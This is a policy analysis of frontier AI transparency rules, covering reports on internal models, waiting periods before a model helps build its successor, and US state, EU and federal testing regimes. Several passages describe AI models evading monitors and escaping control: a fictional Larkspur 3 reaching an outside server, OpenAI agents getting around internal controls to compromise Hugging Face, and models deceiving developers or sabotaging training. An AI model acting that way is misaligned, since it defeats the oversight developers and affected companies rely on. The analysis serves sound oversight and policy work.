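Information about safety mitigations needs more care. Developers should say how they monitor the model, whether they have tested its ability to evade the monitors, and how it performs on tests of misalignment and of whether people can follow its reasoning. A general account of how a company trains a model to behave well rarely exposes a weakness, but a detailed description of a monitor might help an intruder, or the model itself, evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore show such details only to trusted outsiders.

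The last category, governance, covers which uses the company forbids, who has access, which behaviours it watches for, how it will respond and how often it reviews its rules. Publishing these details can backfire if a company points to a rival's weaker rules to justify not improving its own.

The researchers prioritise four questions for companies that can't answer everything. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them? How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models? Which safety mitigations are in place? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

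A public summary that answers these questions can be short. The one for Larkspur 3 might read:

> Since 20 April our engineers have used an unreleased model, Larkspur 3, to write training code. It is much better than our public model at breaking into networks and about equal to it at biology. A human expert reads 40 percent of its changes to the training code before they take effect, and an older model checks the rest. Monitors look for attempts to turn off logging or connect to outside networks, and stop the run if they find one. On 12 June they missed such an attempt, and the model reached another company's server. We told that company the same day and have suspended tests of this kind until we fix the monitors.

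The confidential version for a safety agency would add the full test results, the design of the monitors and how the model got out.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Regulators can enforce a fixed date more easily. A report after a change is more informative, but it depends on the developer to notice the change and admit that it matters. "Significant" still needs a definition. As one option, the researchers discuss requiring a new report whenever a change undermines the developer's published argument that its use of the model is safe. The developer would then file a full report after a large jump in ability and only a brief confirmation after a quarter with little change. The researchers would still require a report on any new privileged use, even if the developer considers the risk unchanged.

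They also prefer a separate periodic report over a chapter in each system card, because a system card covers one release and a company could leave out internal work unrelated to that release.

### Disclosing AI's part in building new models

Reports on individual models may not show how quickly a company is automating its research with AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the US government to collect that information. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes adapting the rules for publicly traded companies, which file quarterly reports and extra ones after major events. AI developers would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. The plan covers companies that have started training a model with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations and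 spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Companies would mainly have to report figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examines. They could add their own estimates of how many hours of research the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report whether human oversight is meaningful. That depends partly on whether people can and do step in before other work relies on the AI's output, and whether they have time to check each action, so having an engineer approve thousands of changes an hour would not count as effective oversight.

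The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, testing and oversight. The government would publish an annual report combining data from all the companies. It could punish knowingly false statements, but no developer would be penalized just for a truthful disclosure. ARI argues that automated research could speed up every other danger, and that people see less of the work as more of it is automated. It hopes the data will help settle whether AI that builds AI leads to runaway acceleration or stalls.

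In October ARI proposed that developers disclose whether and how much they use their own technology to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, noted that the proposal came while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* puts more weight on openness to the public and recommends that companies share information with it on trends and risks in automating research.

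ARI's measures could miss important changes. Choosing which experiments to run takes little computing, so a company could hand that decision to AI without much effect on the share of computing it reports. The share of work that people review doesn't show whether they catch the errors, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that a fuller measure could also track the defects reviewers find. Until regulators define a material change, each company decides for itself when the four days begin.

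A more basic objection is that officials might watch a company automate its research but have no power to slow the automation. ARI shares this concern, and its plan also includes binding safety standards and an emergency power to halt dangerous work. In September ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups wrote that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

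### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

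Disclosure would be more useful if companies had to wait before using a new model to build the next one. A company that reports every quarter may otherwise have used the model this way for weeks before officials hear of it. If the company reported the model on the first day of a 90-day wait, a safety agency would have almost three months to test it or object before that work began.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number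 is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI systems are improving themselves, six more generations of Claude will pass before they reach a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to only 84 days.

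The actual delay could be shorter still, because a company can keep using its previous model while it waits. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The exact numbers depend on the forecast's assumptions, but the delays are this short because the previous model is only slightly worse, so the company loses little by using it longer. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two, which would take much longer waits or other limits as well.

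Anthropic's commitment also leaves two gaps that disclosure could help close. The 14 days start after training, but staff may use unfinished versions of a model before then. The commitment also covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so a new model could be used for safety research or security work from the first day. Much of that work is valuable, but some of it involves the same code and data as capabilities research. Outsiders can judge whether a company is observing the waiting period only if it reports which versions it is using and for which tasks, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

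### Making the model public during the wait

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they needed to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, had been public for at least 90 days.

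Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building interfaces, consulting lawyers and arranging secure hosting with cloud partners. New models may also become unpopular as they threaten more jobs. Even a constant delay would matter more if progress sped up. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every two months instead of every 3.6, a model three months ahead of the public one could handle tasks 2.8 times as long, rather than 1.8 times.

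Patel responds to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such models are far too dangerous to build their own successors. He reasons that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging the next model's training.

His reply is persuasive about misalignment, because a company that suspects a model of hiding its reasoning should not let it write training code. It is less persuasive about misuse, where the danger comes from the user. Someone among millions of customers may want to make a biological weapon, while a company can vet the few employees who have access. A model with weak biology safeguards could therefore be too dangerous to release and still fairly safe for those employees to use on ordinary code. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography pose a similar problem,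 since a public version with imperfect safeguards might help attackers find the same weaknesses before operators have upgraded their systems.

The rule would also reward companies for rushing safeguards, because the sooner they finished them, the sooner they could use the model for their own research. The public would learn least about the abilities that the safeguards block, which in biology and cybersecurity are the ones officials most need to understand. Independent evaluators could use the less restricted internal version during the same 90 days. They would probably miss some of the surprises that customers find, because there would be far fewer of them, but they would be testing the version the company is about to use in building the next model.

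## What the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require

Most proposals for reports on internal models would add to existing laws. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. All four laws require companies to disclose information they once shared voluntarily, but none of the state laws requires a developer to disclose what it has not tested.

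California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The rewritten version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies that sign it can meet those duties.

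### How the state laws work

California's law holds large frontier developers to their own promises. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, each must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its weights and the risks of internal use. The company chooses its own standards on each subject. The state can fine a company for skipping an uplift trial before a release only if the company promised to run one before every release, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

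New York's wording leaves less room for vagueness than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California asks only how it "approaches" them. In all three states, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't drop a commitment without telling the public.

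When a company releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers have to include little more than contact details, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

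The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has most of the same requirements and adds a yearly independent audit. Large developers must also provide their summaries in machine-readable form, which would make companies' reports easier to compare.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
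| Covered developers | Those that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above $10^{25}$ operations or if the Commission designates the model |
| Published | Safety framework, and a report at release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data. Under the Code, also summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
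| Sent only to an authority | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule. Also a statement of ownership | As in New York | Technical documentation on request. Under the Code, the full framework and model report |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | As in New York | "Without undue delay". Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
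| Permitted redactions | To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. The company must explain them and keep the original for five years | The same | The same | Companies may shorten public summaries to protect safeguards and commercial secrets. Authorities must keep what they receive confidential |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | No provision | Similar to California | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies |
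| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must state what is untested or unknown | No | No, but the state can add reporting duties | No | In part |
| Covers purely internal models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million state fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. In the states, bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by the attorney general will probably deter a large company more than the fine. The states' civil penalties for missing documents, misleading statements and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report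 incidents but faces no fine under these acts if it doesn't.

### Which dangers count

The states define catastrophic risk, in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

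Under that last condition, an attack can count if a model breaks into a bank by itself, but seems not to count if the model finds the method and human hackers carry it out, however much damage they do. On a plain reading, the state laws would therefore not have required a risk assessment of the main danger in the December 2026 cryptography case, which is that people might use the models' discoveries to break encryption. The definition is also limited to a "single incident", so a model that enabled a thousand separate thefts of $10 million each would contribute to $10 billion in losses without meeting it.

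The European Code is broader than the state definition. Its signatories must assess whether a model could enable large-scale cyberattacks, whoever carries them out. They must also assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers' own frameworks are often broader than the state definition too, and companies in the United States test how much a model helps human hackers mainly because of these frameworks.

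### No duty to say what nobody tested

SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it made and their results. If it never tested whether its model could take over a company network, it has no such test to summarise. A developer can also follow the law but leave readers badly informed about the tests it did run. The developer of the fictional Larkspur 2 could probably meet the duty by stating only that it found no evidence the model could take over a network. The law doesn't specifically require a developer to report the number of trials, the budget, the results of human professionals or the conditions it didn't test.

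The ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk comes closest to a duty of candour. Suppose the developer knew that six of the 20 attempts had stopped because the money ran out, and wrote "no evidence" anyway. The attorney general could argue that the sentence misled readers. The developer would reply that it was true, and that the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general would have a much easier case against a company that invented a test result than against one that omitted a reason for doubt.

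A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, so readers at least know that it is withholding something. The law has no similar requirement for questions that a developer identified but didn't answer.

New York came close to mentioning the limits of a developer's knowledge, though only for incidents. Under the governor's memo of December 2025, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, an incident report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe "limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". The amending bill omits this wording, but it lets the state's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, consider further reporting or publication requirements that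 would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to require a short list of the capability questions that a developer identified but left open, without a new law.

European law requires more. Providers of general-purpose models must give the businesses that build on them enough information to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". Signatories of the Code must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities, how its scores compare with those of humans, where applicable, and what they are unsure of in how people will use it. These disclosures are much closer to the fuller Larkspur 2 entry. But the full report goes to officials, and the public gets at most a summary. A company can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the act.

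### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws apply before a model is released. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", normally every three months.

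The duty to summarize "any" assessments covers only those that exist, so how much officials learn depends on how often the company's framework commits it to carry them out. California also lets the developer set a different schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the developer gives written notice, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it. None of the three states specifies what a summary must contain, which is why Charnock and colleagues drew up their list of questions.

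Suppose the developer of the fictional Larkspur 3 is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full and files at the end of each quarter. The first summary covering its engineers' use of the model would reach California's Office of Emergency Services on 30 June, 71 days after that use began. The summary would be confidential, and the public would learn about the model's abilities only at its release on 1 September.

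The EU's AI Act would require the developer to contact the authorities much earlier if it planned to sell the model in Europe. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the computing threshold, which could mean January, when training started. That notice would contain little information about what the model can do, and the fuller report under the Code is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the company never intended to sell the model, the act might not apply. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes the training code for a commercial product is "essential" to that product.

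The American laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, so a model that only selected organisations may use, like Mythos 5.2, still needs a transparency report. Giving an outside evaluator access to a model doesn't count as deployment. This exception is sensible because otherwise a company would have to publish its report before outsiders had finished the tests whose results belong in it.

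### Why the laws count computing power

Lawmakers had to decide which companies to cover before anyone knew what future models could do. The states chose a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order. A company can estimate this number before training, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone tests the finished model. The developer must count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run.

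But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and a threshold that stays fixed gets less reliable as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every $h$ years, an ability that takes $C_0$ operations today will take

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

operations after $t$ years. With $h = 1$, an assumption made only for illustration, an ability that takes $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations today would fall to the threshold in two years, and a developer could then produce it without the law applying. A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the state laws don't say whether the computing behind those outputs counts. Nor do they count the computing spent on running a finished model, although the attack on shortened AES took about $100,000 of it.

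The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and trained one of the world's most capable models could avoid most of the duties if it had little revenue that year. ARI's proposal for federal reporting would cover such a company because it is based on what a developer spends on training instead of what it earns. The state laws include the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm can't get under the threshold by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary.

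A threshold based on tested capability would target the danger directly. But the developer would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied, and it would benefit from testing badly. Even an honest developer could wrongly conclude that it was exempt after the model failed a few tests.

The EU combines these approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure, has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its benchmark results, number of users and other criteria. This is the better design because the threshold applies to a company before anyone has tested its model, and officials can still add a small model that turns out to be dangerous, although they have to notice it first.

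California's computing power threshold may change. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because usually only the developer and its cloud provider know how much a training run used.

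### Which incidents companies must report

The state laws require developers to report only four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

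A foreign government could therefore copy a frontier model's weights, and the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone had been hurt. This is hard to defend, because others should be warned before the thief uses the model. Under the European Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the definition applies in practice. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, describes how OpenAI's agents got around internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. A duty to report would therefore depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a materially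 higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI made the incident public, but California's law would probably not have required a report if the models had only used a route that was left open and unmonitored.

Larkspur 3 reached another company's server on 12 June, and the developer's duty to report this could also depend on whether the model tricked its monitors. If it did and the developer noticed that day, a report could be due by 27 June in California and would be due by 15 June under the New York and Illinois rules. If the monitors merely failed, the developer might have no duty to report, even though the other company would be no better off.

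The reporting period also starts earlier in New York and Illinois. In California it starts when a company discovers an incident. In the other two states it starts when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so the company can't wait for a long internal inquiry to confirm it. All three states let the company amend its report later, which makes a 72-hour deadline reasonable. But a deadline doesn't help if the company doesn't look for incidents, and the laws don't say how thoroughly it must search. Anthropic did search its test transcripts, and its first scan missed one of four break-ins.

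Merken and Scarcella found no general federal disclosure duty that fills these gaps. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. State laws require notice when personal data leaks, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its product's safety. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

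State reports are also confidential and exempt from public records laws, so outsiders usually can't find out whether a company reported an incident or what it wrote. California must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because only a handful of companies report, officials may have to keep these summaries general to avoid identifying anyone.

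### Who may speak up

If a company leaves something out of its documents, an employee may be the only person able to tell the authorities. California forbids a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with directors, except any director accused in them.

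In California, if a covered employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower protections but not this rule. New York's final law has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, though other employment laws still apply.

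California's definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a dangerous ability may not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. The required belief is also hard to support when a model's capabilities are unknown. A tester who knows that the company skipped an important biology test can't easily show a specific danger, because the test that would have shown it never took place. If the company's framework promised the test, however, skipping it is a violation that she can report. More detailed frameworks therefore give whistleblowers better protection, and they also make companies easier to fine.

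### "Trust but verify" after the first year

*Trust but Verify* (November 2026) is a guide to carrying out SB 53, written by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other institutions. It describes a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. The researchers have close ties to the organizations they write about. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, and another has joined Anthropic.

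SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. But the act gives no agency an express power to inspect a model, order a test or demand the unredacted version of a document. It doesn't require an outside audit either. A company need only describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how much they were involved, even if they weren't involved at all. From 2028, audits under Illinois law will provide some of the missing verification.

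California's law has been in effect for less than a year, and there is little public evidence on whether it changes what companies do. Several large developers already published frameworks and system cards before the law required them, so the existence of these documents is weak evidence of its effect. Stronger evidence would be a company publishing them for the first time, or a framework becoming more specific. The first official figures, on incidents and on employees' reports, are due from 1 January 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect that day, so they have no record yet.

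GovAI and its co-authors consider the law a critical first step. They want California to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The choices still open include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. How detailed the frameworks are probably matters most, because both fines and whistleblower protection depend on what the company promised.

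### The federal bills and the fight over state law

Congress could replace much of this with a national law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would set federal rules for frontier models and give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a basis in statute. It would also preempt certain state laws on AI development, barring states from enforcing them for three years, but would leave laws on how people use AI in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state frontier laws.

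On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill would require model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with greater duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

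The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). This argument has some merit. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, even though its voters don't represent the rest of the country. State emergency offices also lack the secret intelligence and specialist testers that federal agencies have. Those agencies already test some models under Executive Order 14409, using unpublished criteria.

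The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker so far, because the three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definitions. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and undergoes Illinois's audit will meet most of the requirements of all three. The states have also planned for a federal law. California and New York can let a company satisfy their incident rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if it includes independent audits that are at least as demanding. The complaint would become stronger if a dozen more states passed laws with different thresholds and definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries already disagree on scope and key terms, and that such details have often held up legislation.

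When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so at least some developers find state rules tolerable. Congress could endanger the public by removing the state duties before an equivalent federal duty takes effect. Even a temporary gap would be harmful, because if METR's trend continues, the length of tasks that the best models can handle will grow a thousandfold in three years.

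The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It would accept a similar bill that displaced fewer state laws and gave federal agencies somewhat stronger powers. Congress could displace fewer state laws by adopting the states' own rule, which displaces a state duty only where federal law imposes an equal or stricter one. The White House would object that states could then keep regulating whatever Congress had left out, including audits if the final bill dropped them.

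SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override a duty to disclose. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and the two House proposals will lapse if it hasn't passed them by then.

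## Government testing under unpublished criteria

The state laws rely mostly on what companies write about their own models. The federal government tests some models itself, and its results could be used to check the developers' accounts. But it hasn't published the rules for this testing, and in the summer of 2026 its civilian testing centre stopped publishing results.

### The steps in Executive Order 14409

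President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
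3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then gives early access to "trusted partners", which it selects together with the government. The idea is that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers get it.

Under the order, the 30 days come before trusted partners get access to the model, though many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the model may stay with those partners, so its release could come much more than 30 days after the company submits it.

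Formally, developers may decline to participate. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, secured the voluntary wording and the 30-day limit while others pushed for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon wouldn't make a model a covered model.

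The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which sets out how developers take part. It also lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order therefore allowed most of the secrecy that followed but did not require it.

### From the order to the refusal

Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to stop publishing reports on models, according to the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it tells the agencies to consult NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

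Officials finished the AI framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later the White House declined to say what was in it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official said that although the contents were unclassified, the government would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone".

On 4 August the White House went over the framework with selected companies, and some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt, though *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the industry they might include open models later. During the review, the company has to keep the model in a high-security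 environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage is more relevant to what customers will get, but it comes late for a model already in internal use. For example, the developer of the fictional Larkspur 3 plans to release the model on 1 September and might submit it at the start of August. By then, its engineers would have spent 15 weeks using the model to write training code.

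On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the legal authority, but not for the classified benchmark or thresholds. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a software vulnerability clearinghouse that the same order had created. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

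On 30 October, the government refused to release the key documents. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and relied partly on an exemption for classified information. Its use of that exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later.

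The list of refused documents includes 28 messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, that told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. Officials were therefore choosing partners both before and after they finished the framework. The only record the government cited for its legal authority was the draft of an executive order from May. If it has no other, the process may rest on the president's instructions rather than a power that Congress granted.

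By November the administration had renamed the testing centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from that month carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

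Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The AP report gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing one because the centre no longer publishes its findings.

### What unclear rules cost

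On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it had to switch off both models for everyone.

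The government then let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but did not name them or explain how it had chosen them. According to Anthropic's notice, reproduced in Willison (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company planned to start restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The government had not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

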